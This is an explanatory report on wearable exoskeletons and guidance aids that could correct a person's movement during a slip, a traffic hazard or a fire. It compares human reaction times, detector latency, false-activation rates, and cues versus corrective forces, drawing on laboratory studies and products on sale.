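# Wearable AI that corrects a person's movement in an emergency: timing, authority and human judgement

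## How a wearable device can move a person, and how fast people react

Some wearable devices can move the wearer as well as warn them, by turning a joint, pulling a limb or making a muscle contract. Engineers have begun to ask whether such a device could correct the wearer's movement in an emergency such as a slip, an approaching car or a building fire. Most of the evidence comes from small laboratory studies of exoskeletons, which are worn frames or boots with motors that apply torque (turning force) at the joints.

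Suppose a woman walking in motorised boots lands her right heel on ice. In *Unveiling human biomechanics*, Ribeiro, Armada and colleagues (2024) compiled a timeline of such slips from earlier experiments. The foot starts to slide 60 to 120 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) after the heel lands. Her knee straightens fastest about 111 ms into the slide, but the slip is still causing that movement. Her muscles respond at 160 to 200 ms, and her other leg begins its recovery movement at about 200 ms. The recovery step lasts 410 ms in young adults and 480 ms in older ones.

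The wearer's time budget runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment when a correction can still prevent harm. On ice it is a fraction of a second, and boots that correct a slide have to detect it and push within that time. With a car the budget may be a few seconds, and in a fire it may be minutes.

### The control loop and its delays

Any device of this kind runs a control loop, in which it repeatedly senses, decides and acts. Kim, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *More isn't always better*, built a simple one. Ten healthy young adults stood on a platform that jerked backwards by 15 cm, wearing boots with a motor at each ankle. A small computer read the boots' motion sensors every 5 ms and compared the readings with two thresholds. It treated the floor as having moved if either boot accelerated backwards at more than 147 cm/s² (about 15% of gravity) and sideways at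 less than 98 cm/s². The motors then pressed the toes down, with torque that peaked after 50 ms and fell back to zero by 200 ms.

The boots did not use the fourth step, sensing again, during that push. The torque followed a preset curve over time, so after the trigger the boots would have pushed the same way whatever the wearer's body did in the next fifth of a second. More elaborate machines keep adjusting. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, describes a high-level controller that sets a target torque or path to suit the task and the wearer, and a low-level controller that controls the motor to follow it.

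Latency is the delay between an event and the device's response, including sensing, computing and the build-up of force. Beck, Shepherd and colleagues (2023) measured it with boots of the same make in *Exoskeletons need to react faster than physiological responses to improve standing balance*. Torque began 68 ms after the floor moved and took another 50 ms to reach its peak of 30 newton-metres, so the full push arrived at about 118 ms. A 5 ms computing cycle explains little of that delay. The rest presumably came from waiting for the acceleration to cross the threshold, filtering the signal and getting the motor and its cable to pull.

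The soft layers between the machine and the bone delay the force that reaches the body. Liu and colleagues cite a measurement in which these layers absorbed about 55% of the device's work while the load was building and returned most of it later, which delayed the help at the ankle. A device is therefore slower on a leg than its motor's data sheet suggests. Across published slip-recovery designs, Ribeiro and colleagues found detection times from 30 to 300 ms after the slip and actuation times from 200 to 350 ms. By the slow end of that range, the wearer's own muscles have started to respond.

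A wearable device can give the wearer a cue or apply a corrective force. A cue is a sound, vibration or spoken instruction, and it changes nothing unless the wearer acts on it. A corrective force acts whether or not the wearer responds. It may come from a motor or from the wearer's own muscle under electrical stimulation (current through the skin that makes the muscle contract). Passive protection, such as padding or an airbag over the hips, softens the landing without changing the movement. The important difference for timing is that, unlike a corrective force, a cue adds the wearer's entire reaction time to the device's latency.

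### How long people take

The size of that addition depends on what the person must do in response to the cue. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 New Zealand adults press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. In a companion test on the same day, reported in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,466 people from the same pool of volunteers had to choose between two buttons, pressing one for a blue letter P and the other for anything else. The table compares the averages from both tests with the balance figures.

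| Time after the event | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 68 ms | The floor has shifted and motorised boots begin to push | Beck and colleagues |
| about 100 ms | The wearer's calf muscle becomes active | Beck and colleagues |
| about 130 ms | The wearer's ankle begins to push back | Beck and colleagues |
| about 200 ms | A later phase of the balance response, which probably involves the cortex, takes effect | Kim and colleagues |
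| 231 ms | A finger presses a button at a visual signal | Woods and colleagues |
| 550 ms | A finger presses the right one of two buttons | Woods and colleagues |

The data in the balance rows come from healthy young adults standing still. Kim and colleagues analysed data from the same larger experiment as Beck and colleagues, so their results are not independent confirmation of each other. Response times vary more for slips in mid-stride. *Tripping Elicits Earlier and Larger Deviations in Linear Head Acceleration* cites leg-muscle responses from 90 to 300 ms after a slip begins, with the quickest muscles responding at 90 to 160 ms, somewhat earlier than the range Ribeiro and colleagues give. A fair working figure for the first response is 100 to 150 ms.

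Button-press times also vary between studies. Screen and mouse delays account for about 18 ms of the 231 ms, which leaves 213 ms for the person. Woods and colleagues list other large studies with times from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms, partly because of slower equipment. The largest of these, with more than 107,000 people, averaged 261 ms. Most adults take 200 to 270 ms to respond to a simple signal when their finger is already on the button.

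Age slows reactions more when people have to choose a response. Simple reactions slowed by about half a millisecond per year of age, while choice reactions slowed by 2.8 ms per year, from roughly 475 ms in the youngest group to 590 ms in people aged 59 to 65. A smaller test of wrist movements, in *Quantitative evaluation of age-related decline in control of preprogramed movement*, found a steeper slowing of simple reactions, from 230 ms in the young group to 270 ms in middle age and 310 ms in the oldest group. Older adults also take twice as long as young people to perceive that they are falling, according to research cited in *Inhibitory Control and Fall Prevention*. Cues therefore work least well for older adults, who have the most to gain from a device.

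If the boots in the bus-stop scene detect the slide in 30 ms, the fastest time in the published designs, and buzz at once, the woman's simplest possible response comes at about 260 ms, after her legs have begun reacting on their own. If she has to work out from the buzz which way to step, the total is closer to 580 ms. Reactions to a vibration may differ somewhat from reactions to a light, and a step takes longer to organise than a finger press, but neither difference would make the cue fast enough for a slip. A person does have time to respond to a cue about a car that is still four seconds away, even if reacting takes half a second.

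### Why a balance response is not a decision

A wearer has not yet chosen a response 100 ms after being knocked off balance. In *Precise cortical contributions to sensorimotor feedback control during reactive balance*, Boebinger, Payne and colleagues (2024) stood 17 young adults on a platform that jerked backwards by small, medium or large amounts, and recorded their calf muscle activity and brain waves. A sharp wave from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain on which deliberate choice depends, peaked at 137 ms on average. The first burst of muscle activity starts at about 100 ms, too early for that wave to have driven it. The researchers attribute the burst to faster circuits below the cortex.

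They could also reproduce most of the muscle activity with a formula:

muscle activity(t) = max(0, k₁·d(t − λ) + k₂·v(t − λ) + k₃·a(t − λ))

Here d, v and a are the displacement, velocity and acceleration of the body's centre of mass relative to the feet. The k values are weights that the researchers fitted to the recordings, and λ is a delay, which averaged 107 ms when Kim and colleagues fitted a similar model to ankle torque. In the formula, the muscle pulls harder the further and faster the body is toppling, after a delay of about a tenth of a second. The formula does not compare one course of action with another.

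For small jerks of the platform, the single loop accounted for 82% of the variation in muscle activity. For the largest jerks it accounted for only 60%, because it could not produce a second burst of activity that appeared at around 200 to 300 ms. Adding a second, slower loop of the same form raised the figure to 70%. The second burst grew as the task became harder, and Boebinger and colleagues presume that the signal causing it passes through the cortex.

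This is still a presumption, because it rests on timing and on how well the model fits. Jansen, Mensink and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical responses to balance perturbations persist without active postural control*, found that the same brain wave persisted when a machine moved ten people passively through the motion, even though their balance-correcting muscle activity dropped by 30 to 60%. The wave may therefore reflect surprise more than it drives a correction. The cortex may also be involved earlier. *Contribution of primary motor cortex to compensatory balance reactions* cites an experiment by Gage and colleagues (2007) in which people reached for a handle twice as fast when they were losing their balance as when they reached at will, although the instructions and the pattern of arm muscle activity were the same. Reaching for a particular handle seems too specific to be a crude reflex.

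A response made without a decision can still depend on what the person had planned, so it is not necessarily a fixed reflex. Lee and Perreault (2019), in *Stabilizing stretch reflexes are modulated independently*, describe rapid arm responses that come before any voluntary movement and release an action the person had planned before the disturbance. But people cannot assess a new situation and choose a response to it in the first 150 ms.

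Stopping a balance response is hard too. Bolton, Baggett and colleagues (2023), in *Suppressing a Blocked Balance Recovery Step*, had young adults lean forward on a cable and released it without warning. The volunteers had to step forward as fast as possible unless a block stood in the way, as it did on one trial in five. Goggles hid the block until between 50 ms before the release and 25 ms after it. At this hardest setting, 12 volunteers held back the step on 73% of blocked trials on average, with individual scores from 33% to 95%. The experimenters had told them that stepping was the default, and it was usually correct, so we should not expect the same failure rate on a pavement. But the study does show that people sometimes step even when they have good reason, and instructions, not to.

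Whether a device overrules its wearer therefore depends on when it acts. Boots that push at 68 ms act before she has made a choice, so they don't override one, though they may well interfere with her reflexes. A device that turns her away from a kerb after she has had a full second to look at the traffic may be overriding her choice.

Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines sense of agency as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. This feeling can differ from the control a person actually has. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* distinguishes the immediate feeling during a movement from the judgement a person makes about it afterwards.

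Authority is the right and the practical ability to decide which movement happens when the wearer and the device would move differently. If the off switch takes a second to reach, the wearer has authority while walking across a car park but not during a slip, which happens too fast for them to reach the switch.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Makers of powered exoskeletons for ordinary walkers sell them as a way to reduce effort. The devices do not steer wearers out of danger, and their makers do not sell them as able to catch a fall. The Hypershell X Series, a range of hip exoskeletons for hiking and long days on foot, costs between $999 and $1,999. According to T3's *Hypershell’s new AI exoskeleton can sync with your gait in 0.31 seconds*, the company gives its response time as 0.31 seconds. That is the time for matching a walking rhythm, and nobody presents it as a slip response, but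 it is more than twice the time a standing person's ankle needs to start pushing back.

Hypershell's newer Halo adds powered knees for $2,299. Tom's Guide's *This AI-powered exoskeleton supports your entire lower body* (2026) gives November 2026 as the target for its release and repeats the company's statement that the system anticipates the wearer's movement by about 200 ms. This probably doesn't solve the latency problem, because the system anticipates the next part of a movement already under way, and a wearer who hasn't seen a patch of ice hasn't started to react to it. Ascentiz (2026) put its H Series hip exoskeletons on general sale in August at $1,499 and $1,999. The company promises less effort with the wearer "in full control" and states that the product is not a medical device.

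The product that takes over most of the work of balance is for people who cannot walk unaided. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised the sale of Eve, a self-balancing exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft, as Kardoudi (2026), in *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet*, reported in September. Eve lets people with spinal-cord injuries stand and walk indoors with their hands free. Keeping such a person upright is a different job from stepping in, for half a second, on somebody who was walking perfectly well. (Airbag garments and guidance aids for blind walkers are separate kinds of product again.)

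Wearable devices that intervene to correct a healthy person's walking are still at the laboratory stage. In September 2026, Kim and colleagues described balance-augmenting exoskeletons as a "nascent" objective. The designs that Ribeiro and colleagues review include a hip exoskeleton that responds to slips and a knee device whose makers had demonstrated its rapid extension only on a test bench. Much of the engineering effort has gone into adding strength to healthy adults' legs as they walk, which is what the survey by Liu and colleagues mostly covers.

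Stanford HAI's *Building a Wearable That Can Catch You When You Stumble* (2020) describes the plan closest to the bus-stop scene, a project to predict falls from the motion of the wearer's centre of mass and then apply torque at the hip so that the next step lands sooner or in a different place. Karen Liu, the computer scientist who led the project, warned that a push at the wrong moment could itself cause a fall. The team also wanted to add cameras later, so that the device could spot uneven pavement and steer the wearer around it.

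## Detecting the danger while there is still time to act

A correction works only if several delays, added together, fit into the time budget:

sensing + decision + build-up of force + movement of the body ≤ time budget

The device can respond only once the danger shows in something it can measure. It then has to classify the situation as an emergency, its motors have to build up force, and the wearer's body has to move far enough to make a difference. A 70 kg body takes time to change course, so the device has to act well before the impact. If it cues the wearer instead of applying force, the wearer's reaction time replaces the time the motors need to build up force.

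### The sum for a slip

Monaco, Tropea and colleagues (2017) did this calculation for a real device in *An ecologically-controlled exoskeleton can improve balance recovery after slippage*. To their knowledge, nobody had yet linked fall detection to a corrective force from a wearable robot. Their Active Pelvis Orthosis is an exoskeleton that can apply torque at both hips. During normal walking, it follows the wearer's legs without adding torque.

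The software detects a slip by using the repetitive rhythm of walking. It runs a set of adaptive oscillators, small programs that each generate a rhythm and adjust its speed, timing and size until it matches the incoming rhythm. Once they match the wearer's stride, they can predict the hip angle at any moment. The measured angle stays close to the prediction during steady walking and departs from it when a slip disrupts the stride. A large enough difference triggers the correction. Detection took about 350 ms in the trial, and the software needed no training on the individual wearer.

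The exoskeleton then extended the hip of the slipping leg and flexed the other hip to stop the body from sinking. It applied 0.2 newton-metres (Nm) of torque per kilogram of wearer and device together. For a combined 75 kg, that is 15 Nm at each hip, half of what the motorised boots described earlier applied at the ankle. The torque lasted 250 ms. The researchers chose this duration because a fall takes 0.7 to 1 second and they expected detection to take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. By this estimate the correction would end 600 ms into the fall, but it ended at about 650 ms, which leaves 50 ms to spare in the fastest falls and 350 ms in the slowest.

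The trial involved eight older people, with an average age of 69, and two people with above-knee amputations. No participant was over 75 or had fallen in the past six months. They walked in a safety harness on a treadmill with a separate belt for each foot, and at some heel strikes one belt suddenly moved forward. Each person went through two slips with the motors helping and two with the device worn but idle. Five of the older people also slipped without wearing it. The researchers shuffled the order and mixed in trials with no slip, so nobody knew whether a slip was coming or whether the device would help.

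One of the two outcome measures was the margin of stability, which takes account of how fast the body is moving as well as where it is. It starts from an extrapolated position of the centre of mass:

extrapolated position = x + v / √(g/l)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the centre of mass, g is gravity and l is leg length. For a person with legs 0.9 m long, walking at the older group's speed of 0.89 metres per second, the extrapolated position is about 27 cm ahead of the actual one. The margin is the distance from the extrapolated position to the edge of the base of support formed by the feet. A person with a negative margin will fall unless they take another step.

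Both measures were better with the motors helping than with the device idle (p = 0.040 and p = 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05). They also improved in the two amputees, who are too few for a statistical test. The amputees' slips were always on the prosthetic side, because a slip on the sound leg would have dropped their weight onto an unlocked artificial knee. Both are measures of posture at the moment the slipping foot came down again, so they do not show that the device prevented falls.

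Monaco and colleagues report the gain in stability relative to wearing the device switched off. Wearing it switched off made no significant difference compared with not wearing it, but a test on five people could easily miss a modest burden. The trial is therefore decent evidence that switching on the motors helps someone already wearing the device, but weaker evidence that an older person is safer with the device than without it.

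The 350 ms is also surprising because the wearer's own recovery step has begun by then, so this device acted partway through it. Ankle torque helps a person who is standing still only if it comes before the body's own response, but a push at the hip during a recovery step seems to be useful later than that.

A cue at 350 ms would have been of little use, because a wearer choosing between two responses would not have started to act until about 900 ms, by which time the faster falls are over.

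### The same sum for a car and a fire

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If the wearer or the device first detects it 25 m away and the driver does not brake, it arrives in 1.8 seconds.

Suppose the wearer is standing in the middle of the lane. To clear a car 1.8 m wide, she has to move about 1.2 m, which takes about a second at an ordinary walking pace. If she sees the car herself and needs 0.55 seconds to choose a direction, she is clear after 1.55 seconds. If she is looking the other way and depends on a cue, the device also needs time to detect the car. If detection takes 0.3 seconds, the total is 1.85 seconds and the car hits her. A corrective force would save most of her reaction time, assuming generously that a device could move her as fast as she can walk.

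In a building fire, the wearer has minutes to act. If smoke will block the stairs in four minutes and the walk out takes 90 seconds, a device that needs 10 seconds to locate the fire and 20 seconds to give advice still leaves the wearer two minutes to look around, ask a question or disagree. A large AI model responds too slowly to help with a slip, but that delay hardly matters in a fire.

| | Slip, hip exoskeleton | Car, cue | Car, corrective force | Fire, spoken advice |
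|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | 0.7–1 s | 1.8 s | 1.8 s | 240 s |
| Device senses and decides | 0.35 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 10 s |
| Wearer takes in the cue and chooses | – | 0.55 s | – | 20 s to hear the advice |
| Force builds up and body moves | 0.3 s | 1 s | 1.1 s | 90 s |
| Time left | 0.05–0.35 s | none (0.05 s too late) | 0.4 s | 120 s |

The figures for the slip come from Monaco and colleagues' trial, and the 0.55 seconds is the two-button reaction time given earlier. The other entries for the car and the fire are assumptions, but they are good enough to distinguish the three cases. A slip leaves no time for a decision, a car at 25 m leaves time for a snap choice by somebody who is already looking, and a fire leaves time to deliberate. A device would have to recognise the same car 56 m away to give the wearer four seconds' warning.

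### When the clock starts

Detection times from different laboratories are hard to compare because treadmills also take time to respond to commands. *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026) distinguishes the command to the treadmill, sent 0.15 seconds after the heel lands, from the start of the slip, defined as the moment the belt reverses direction. A laboratory that measures from the command will report a longer detection time than one that measures from the belt's reversal, even if their devices are identical.

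Some experiments skip detection. In *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability* (Tagliaferri and Kang, 2026), the program that jerked the treadmill also sent a signal to the hip exoskeleton, so torque could begin 10 ms after the slip did. This is a reasonable way to study what torque does, but no such signal is available on an icy pavement. The researchers wanted the delay to stay below the body's own response time, which they put at about 120 ms. A detector from the same laboratory, discussed below, needs about 231 ms. With that detector added, torque would begin about 240 ms after the slip, about twice the limit.

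Building up force also takes some of the available time. Tagliaferri and Kang raised the torque gradually over the first fifth of each push, because a sudden jump can make the motor unstable. Their pushes lasted from roughly 150 ms to 1.2 seconds, so the motor reached full torque 30 to 240 ms after the push began.

### Acceleration thresholds and worn motion sensors

The simplest detector compares acceleration with a fixed limit, as the motorised boots did. Detection was easy in that case because the feet of a person standing still should not accelerate at all. In walking, every leg swing and heel strike produces large accelerations, and the detector has to distinguish a slip from these. *Development and Evaluation of a Slip Detection Algorithm for Walking* reports that Lincoln and colleagues used a threshold with an insole that measured acceleration and force, and identified slips with 90%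 accuracy, but tested it on only one person. The same paper mentions a waist-worn sensor that could detect a slip only after the foot had slid more than 5 cm.

Sensors nearer the foot pick up a slip sooner. Zhu and Yi (2023), in *Knee Exoskeleton-Enabled Balance Control of Human Walking Gait With Unexpected Foot Slip*, fixed seven motion sensors to the pelvis, thighs, shins and heels. Their software starts checking for a slip when the heel lands, combining linear acceleration and rotation into a slip indicator. When the indicator crosses a limit, the software registers a slip and starts estimating how fast the foot is sliding. It detected slips in 63 ms on average and caught every slip within 110 ms.

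That is more than five times as fast as the Active Pelvis Orthosis, and the slips were more realistic. Six young adults wearing goggles that hid the floor walked a 7-metre path and stepped on a patch of soapy water. The exoskeleton pushed the free foot down towards a calculated landing spot, slowed the sliding leg, and then stiffened both knees so they would not buckle. In one volunteer, the detector fired at 35 ms and the free foot was on the ground at 180 ms.

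Without an exoskeleton, the volunteers failed to recover in 10 of 16 slips. They failed in 5 when the exoskeleton ran its ordinary walking-assistance program, and in none when it ran the slip-recovery program. These results are striking for such a small trial, but they call for some caution. The volunteers knew that a slip might come and always slipped with the right foot at the same spot, and people get better at recovering from slips with practice. If the conditions came in the same order for everyone, practice would account for part of the improvement.

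The middle figure shows that the ordinary walking program halved the number of failures without detecting slips. It pulled each knee towards a preset angle throughout the stride.

Zhu and Yi criticise the joint-angle method of Monaco and colleagues for taking longer to detect a slip than the wearer's own nervous system, but accept that it was good enough to prevent false positives. Their results from 16 slips per condition cannot show how often their faster detector would fire by mistake over weeks of ordinary walking.

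### Detectors that learn

A machine-learning detector learns from examples which combinations of signals distinguish a slip from a normal step. In an early attempt, Martelli, Artoni and colleagues (*Pre-Impact Fall Detection*, 2014) fed the accelerations of all body segments to a neural network. With 15 young adults, the network reached 95.4% accuracy after an average of 351 ms. Most of the useful information came from the feet and hands, so a device could do nearly as well with fewer sensors.

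In *Real-Time Backward Slip Detection Using a Slip-Inducing System and Machine Learning Methods*, Lee and Ahn (2023) gave their software 0.35 seconds to detect a slip, with 0.3 seconds to record leg movement and 0.05 seconds to classify it. The best of five models, a fairly simple statistical one, was right 87.5% of the time.

The detector from Tagliaferri and Kang's laboratory is easier to follow from the inside. Tagliaferri, Campeggi and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Perturbation Detection via Lower-Limb Kinematic States During Locomotion*, tracked 16 measures of where the feet and the centre of mass were and how fast they were moving. From ten ordinary strides the software learned the mean and standard deviation of each measure at every point in the stride. It then ignored anything within two standard deviations of the mean and combined the rest into one score:

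φ = (1/16) Σ αᵢ / (2Cᵢ + αᵢ)

Here αᵢ is how far measure i lies outside its normal band, and Cᵢ is its standard deviation divided by its mean, so measures that normally vary little count for more. Each term runs from 0 (normal) towards 1 (far outside the band). The detector fires when φ passes 0.125, which could happen when two measures are far outside their bands or when a larger number are slightly outside.

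The researchers chose that limit using recordings of 11 people on a moving platform, where the detector classified 87.7% of strides correctly. They then tested the detector on five young adults who slipped or tripped on a treadmill. It classified 98.8% of strides correctly and took about 231 ms. The data came from motion-capture cameras, and software smoothed the recordings and filled in gaps before the detector processed them. A worn device would have noisier signals and no chance to repair them afterwards.

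For comparison, Tagliaferri and colleagues ran an older method on the platform recordings, one that detects a sudden rise in the angular momentum of the whole body. It detected perturbations about 110 ms sooner but missed 54% of them. Its average delay includes only the perturbations it detected, which were probably the most obvious, so the method looks faster than it would be in use.

Peterson and colleagues (2025), whom Tagliaferri and Kang cite, put the detector on the exoskeleton itself, using machine learning to detect slips with a robotic hip exoskeleton. Everyday devices can also help with detection. In *Automatic Detection of Gait Perturbations With Everyday Wearable Technology*, Feld, Hellmers and colleagues (2025) used the motion sensors in hearing aids and smartphones, as well as professional sensors, to detect treadmill perturbations. They report a recall (the share of real perturbations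 detected) of 0.86 and an F1 score of at least 0.68. The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine. If both figures describe the same results, a little over half the alarms were genuine.

| Detector | Signal | Time to detect | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Yi | Seven worn motion sensors | 63 ms | Caught every slip | Six young adults, soapy floor |
| Tagliaferri and colleagues | Camera-tracked feet and pelvis | 231 ms | 98.8% of strides correct | Five young adults, treadmill |
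| Monaco and colleagues | Hip angle against prediction | 350 ms | Triggered help that improved stability | Eight older adults and two amputees, treadmill |
| Lee and Ahn | Leg movement | 350 ms (fixed limit) | 87.5% correct | 15 people, treadmill |
| Martelli and colleagues | Acceleration of the whole body | 351 ms | 95.4% correct | 15 young adults, perturbations while walking |

Treadmill slips are simpler than real ones. *Simulating Real-World Slips* points out that on a real floor the foot is most likely to slide just after it lands, whereas most treadmill slips reach their top speed in the middle of the step or later. *Higher fall rates and broader kinematic diversity* reports that slips on a slippery floor with nothing to guide the foot also take more varied forms than laboratory slips designed to produce one kind of fall. A detector tuned to one treadmill's jerk may therefore recognise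 that jerk rather than slips in general.

### Predicting a collision

A slip detector reacts to something that has already begun. With a car, the device has to forecast. The usual starting point is to assume that both parties will keep going as they are. If r is the position of the car relative to the wearer and v its relative velocity, the moment of closest approach and the gap at that moment are:

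t = −(r · v) / |v|²

gap = |r + v t|

If the predicted gap between the wearer and the car will soon be small, a collision is coming. A computer can calculate that gap almost instantly. The hard parts are measuring the car's distance and speed from a moving body and guessing what the wearer is about to do.

Suppose a woman is walking towards the road at 1.25 metres per second, on course to reach the middle of the lane at the same moment as a car, 1.8 seconds from now. She is 1.35 m from the strip of road that the car will sweep, and she needs about one step, or 0.6 m, to stop. Because she is already moving, she has to begin stopping within about 0.6 seconds, a third of the time until the car arrives. If she takes 0.55 seconds to act on a cue, it would have to come almost immediately.

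During those 0.6 seconds, a woman who has seen the car and means to stop at the kerb may walk exactly like one who hasn't noticed it, so the formula predicts a collision for both. The device loses the time it needs if it waits to see whether she slows down, but acting immediately means grabbing many people who were about to stop anyway. Tracking where she is looking might help, though better cameras alone would not solve this.

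### Why most activations would be false

Slip detectors face the same trade-off between speed and certainty. In the first few dozen milliseconds, a slip resembles a slightly clumsy step. A device that acts on such weak evidence is often wrong, but waiting for stronger evidence delays its response. False alarms are a bigger problem in daily life than laboratory accuracy suggests, because ordinary steps vastly outnumber slips.

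Suppose a wearer takes 10,000 steps a day and slips once a month. A detector that catches every slip and activates falsely once per 10,000 steps would be right on 99.99% of ordinary steps.

False activations per month: 30 days × 10,000 steps × 1/10,000 = 30

Real slips per month: 1

Share of activations that are false: 30/31, or about 97%

The device gives the wearer a sudden push every day, but only about one push a month responds to a real slip. Many of those slips would have ended harmlessly anyway. One survey of 266 older adults found near-falls three times as common as falls. If that ratio applied here, the device would have one chance to prevent a fall every four months and would give about 120 unnecessary pushes in that time. People forget near-falls more easily than falls, so the true ratio is probably higher and the chances to prevent a fall rarer.

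The detector could make only one false activation in 300,000 steps if half of all activations are to be genuine, and only one in 2.7 million if nine in ten are. No published slip trial comes close to establishing such a rate. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no errors in n attempts can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 300,000 would therefore take 900,000 steps with no false activations, which is three months of walking at 10,000 steps a day.

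In Tagliaferri and colleagues' test, accuracy was 98.8% per stride, or 12 errors in every 1,000 strides. For someone who walks 10,000 steps (5,000 strides) a day, the same error rate in ordinary walking would produce about 60 false activations daily. *A framework to automatically detect near-falls using a wearable inertial measurement cluster* describes a detector that detected all 179 perturbations in its test, only 16 of which were slips. It also gave false alarms in seven of 448 trials of everyday activities such as climbing stairs and standing up, or about one in 64. *The Stumblemeter* reports a single shin sensor that detected all 30 stumbles in a separate experiment with no false positives. It is meant to help clinicians assess a patient's risk of falling, where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter.

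A detector that works well in the laboratory can perform far worse in everyday life. In *Exploring the Application of Machine Learning for Daily‐Life Near‐Fall Detection*, Schmidt, Zieschang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector trained on treadmill perturbations. In the laboratory, it had found 87% of perturbations, and 84% of its alarms had been genuine. The researchers then applied it to a week of recordings from thigh sensors worn by 202 people aged 60 and over who had recently gone to an emergency department after a fall. It classified 58% of two-second stretches of walking as perturbations in the median participant, and 99.9% in the worst case.

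That is about 1,400 alarms per person per day. In an earlier study cited by Schmidt and colleagues, 60 people recorded 71 near-falls in diaries over three months, or about 0.4 per person per month. The researchers suspect that the detector had learned the even pattern of treadmill walking and so treated ordinary hesitations and changes of pace as stumbles. Older and frailer people had more alarms, so the detector may be useful as a rough gauge of how steadily a person walks, but it gives far too many false alarms to trigger a motor.

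The share of activations that are false depends heavily on who wears the device. Schmidt and colleagues' participants took a median of 5,621 steps a day. At one false activation per 10,000 steps, they would get about 17 a month, or roughly 43 for every near-fall at the rate recorded in the diaries. But in another study they cite, five people with a history of falling each had between one and seven near-falls in two weeks. With the same detector, about half to nine-tenths of these people's activations would be false. A slip-catching device therefore makes the most sense for people who stumble often, but engineers usually test it on healthy young adults, for whom it makes the least sense.

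The harm from a false activation depends on what the device does next. Tagliaferri and colleagues regard both unnecessary and missing assistance as a significant injury risk. A full-strength push in mid-stride on the stairs clearly risks injury, but a slight stiffening of the knee might go unnoticed.

### Doing without a trigger

The halved failure rate under Zhu and Yi's ordinary walking program suggests a way around the problem: a device that helps all the time has no trigger to misfire. A related approach lets the help grow as the wearer's balance gets worse. *Human-Centered Stability Augmentation Control for a Hip Exoskeleton* (2026) describes a controller that never has to declare a slip. It calculates an indicator s, which is positive while the centre of mass lies between the rear and front edges of the feet, with some slack at either end. It then combines s with its rate of change:

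h = γ₁ s + γ₂ (rate of change of s) + c

The constants γ₁, γ₂ and c set how cautious the controller is for a particular wearer. At every instant, it computes the smallest torque that keeps h from dropping too quickly towards zero. Someone toppling fast therefore gets help earlier than someone leaning slowly, who gets it when h is close to zero.

Two people tried it. When they slipped on a treadmill, their muscles worked 24% less hard than with the motors off, and the swing in their bodies' angular momentum was 11% smaller. The controller responds later than this description suggests, because it smooths its motion data over 71 samples taken at 200 per second. A plain average over that window lags behind the movement by about 175 ms, which is longer than the wearer's own first response takes.

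The system also uses a boundary, which the researchers set for each person so that the motors stayed effectively inactive during steady walking at three speeds. Schmidt and colleagues' results show that steady treadmill walking is the easiest case. A wearer who bends to tie a shoe or lunges for a closing door may cross the boundary through a deliberate movement. If the motors responded by mistake, they would begin with a light push rather than a full one, which is easier to tolerate.

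## Choosing between a cue, a steering signal, a force and passive protection

A buzz at the wrong moment is easier to tolerate than even a light push. Because so many activations are likely to be false, designers have good reason to prefer gentle methods, but these are often too slow or too weak. The choice depends on how soon a correction takes effect, how strongly it moves the body, whether the wearer can resist it and how harmful or disruptive a false activation would be.

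Steering signals fall between cues and strong corrective forces, and they change the direction of someone who is already walking. One type stimulates a thigh muscle, which makes it a weak corrective force. Another passes a small current behind the ears and applies no force, because the wearer's own balance responses turn the body.

### Cues: a navigation aid for blind people

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a navigation aid that guides the user only with cues (*Human-centred design and fabrication of a wearable multimodal visual assistance system*). A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view, sits on a pair of 3D-printed glasses. The user also wears a small Raspberry Pi computer that does all the processing, so the aid needs no network connection. The system weighs 195 g without its battery.

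The user names a target, such as a chair, and the software locates it in the camera image. The software then checks the way ahead for obstacles in two ways. It detects tall and hanging objects by flagging anything closer than a set distance. It detects low objects and holes by comparing the image with a curve of how distance should increase over clear ground. At its best setting, the second method detected 95% of obstacles in the researchers' own test images. The software divides the view into seven vertical strips and picks the clear one that needs the smallest turn.

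The user hears the direction as very short sounds through bone-conduction earphones, which vibrate the skull and leave the ears open. Twelve visually impaired people tried these sounds, continuously varying 3D sound and spoken instructions, and they turned fastest and most accurately with the short sounds. Spoken instructions were easy to understand but took longer to play, and that delay matters much more at a kerb than in a fire.

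Vibrating patches on the wrists cover the sides. A distance sensor on one finger triggers the patch when something comes closer than a limit the user can set between 5 and 40 cm. The vibration starts within 18 ms, whereas the camera and its software take 250 ms per cycle.

After training in virtual reality, the same 12 people walked through an unfamiliar maze with a path of about 25 m. They took about 25% less time and covered about 25% less distance than with a white cane. Adding the wrist patches cut collisions by 67% compared with the glasses alone, but the published comparison doesn't include a collision count for the cane. Before training, nine of the 12 had collided with something or failed to finish unaided, but all 12 finished afterwards. Eight more people used the system in real rooms and outdoors, in some cases among moving obstacles.

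In a pilot study, trained users walked at an average of only 0.34 metres per second, so a 40 cm gap would take 1.2 seconds to close. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.25 metres per second, it would close in 0.32 seconds. The patch takes 18 ms to respond and the wearer's simplest reaction takes at least 200 ms, which leaves at most about 0.1 seconds to move. Faster electronics would barely help, because the wearer's reaction accounts for nearly all the delay.

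Cues do well on the other two tests. The wearer can ignore them, and a false one usually causes only a needless sidestep, though wearers will presumably learn to ignore a patch that buzzes too often. *Follow, listen, feel and go* (2016) compares a system that could force a turn with three that only gave directions, using a robotic walking frame, which the user pushes rather than wears. The paper suggests that touch cues could be the best compromise between precision, freedom and mental effort where corridors cross at right angles. The testers were young volunteers who were finding their way, not responding to an emergency.

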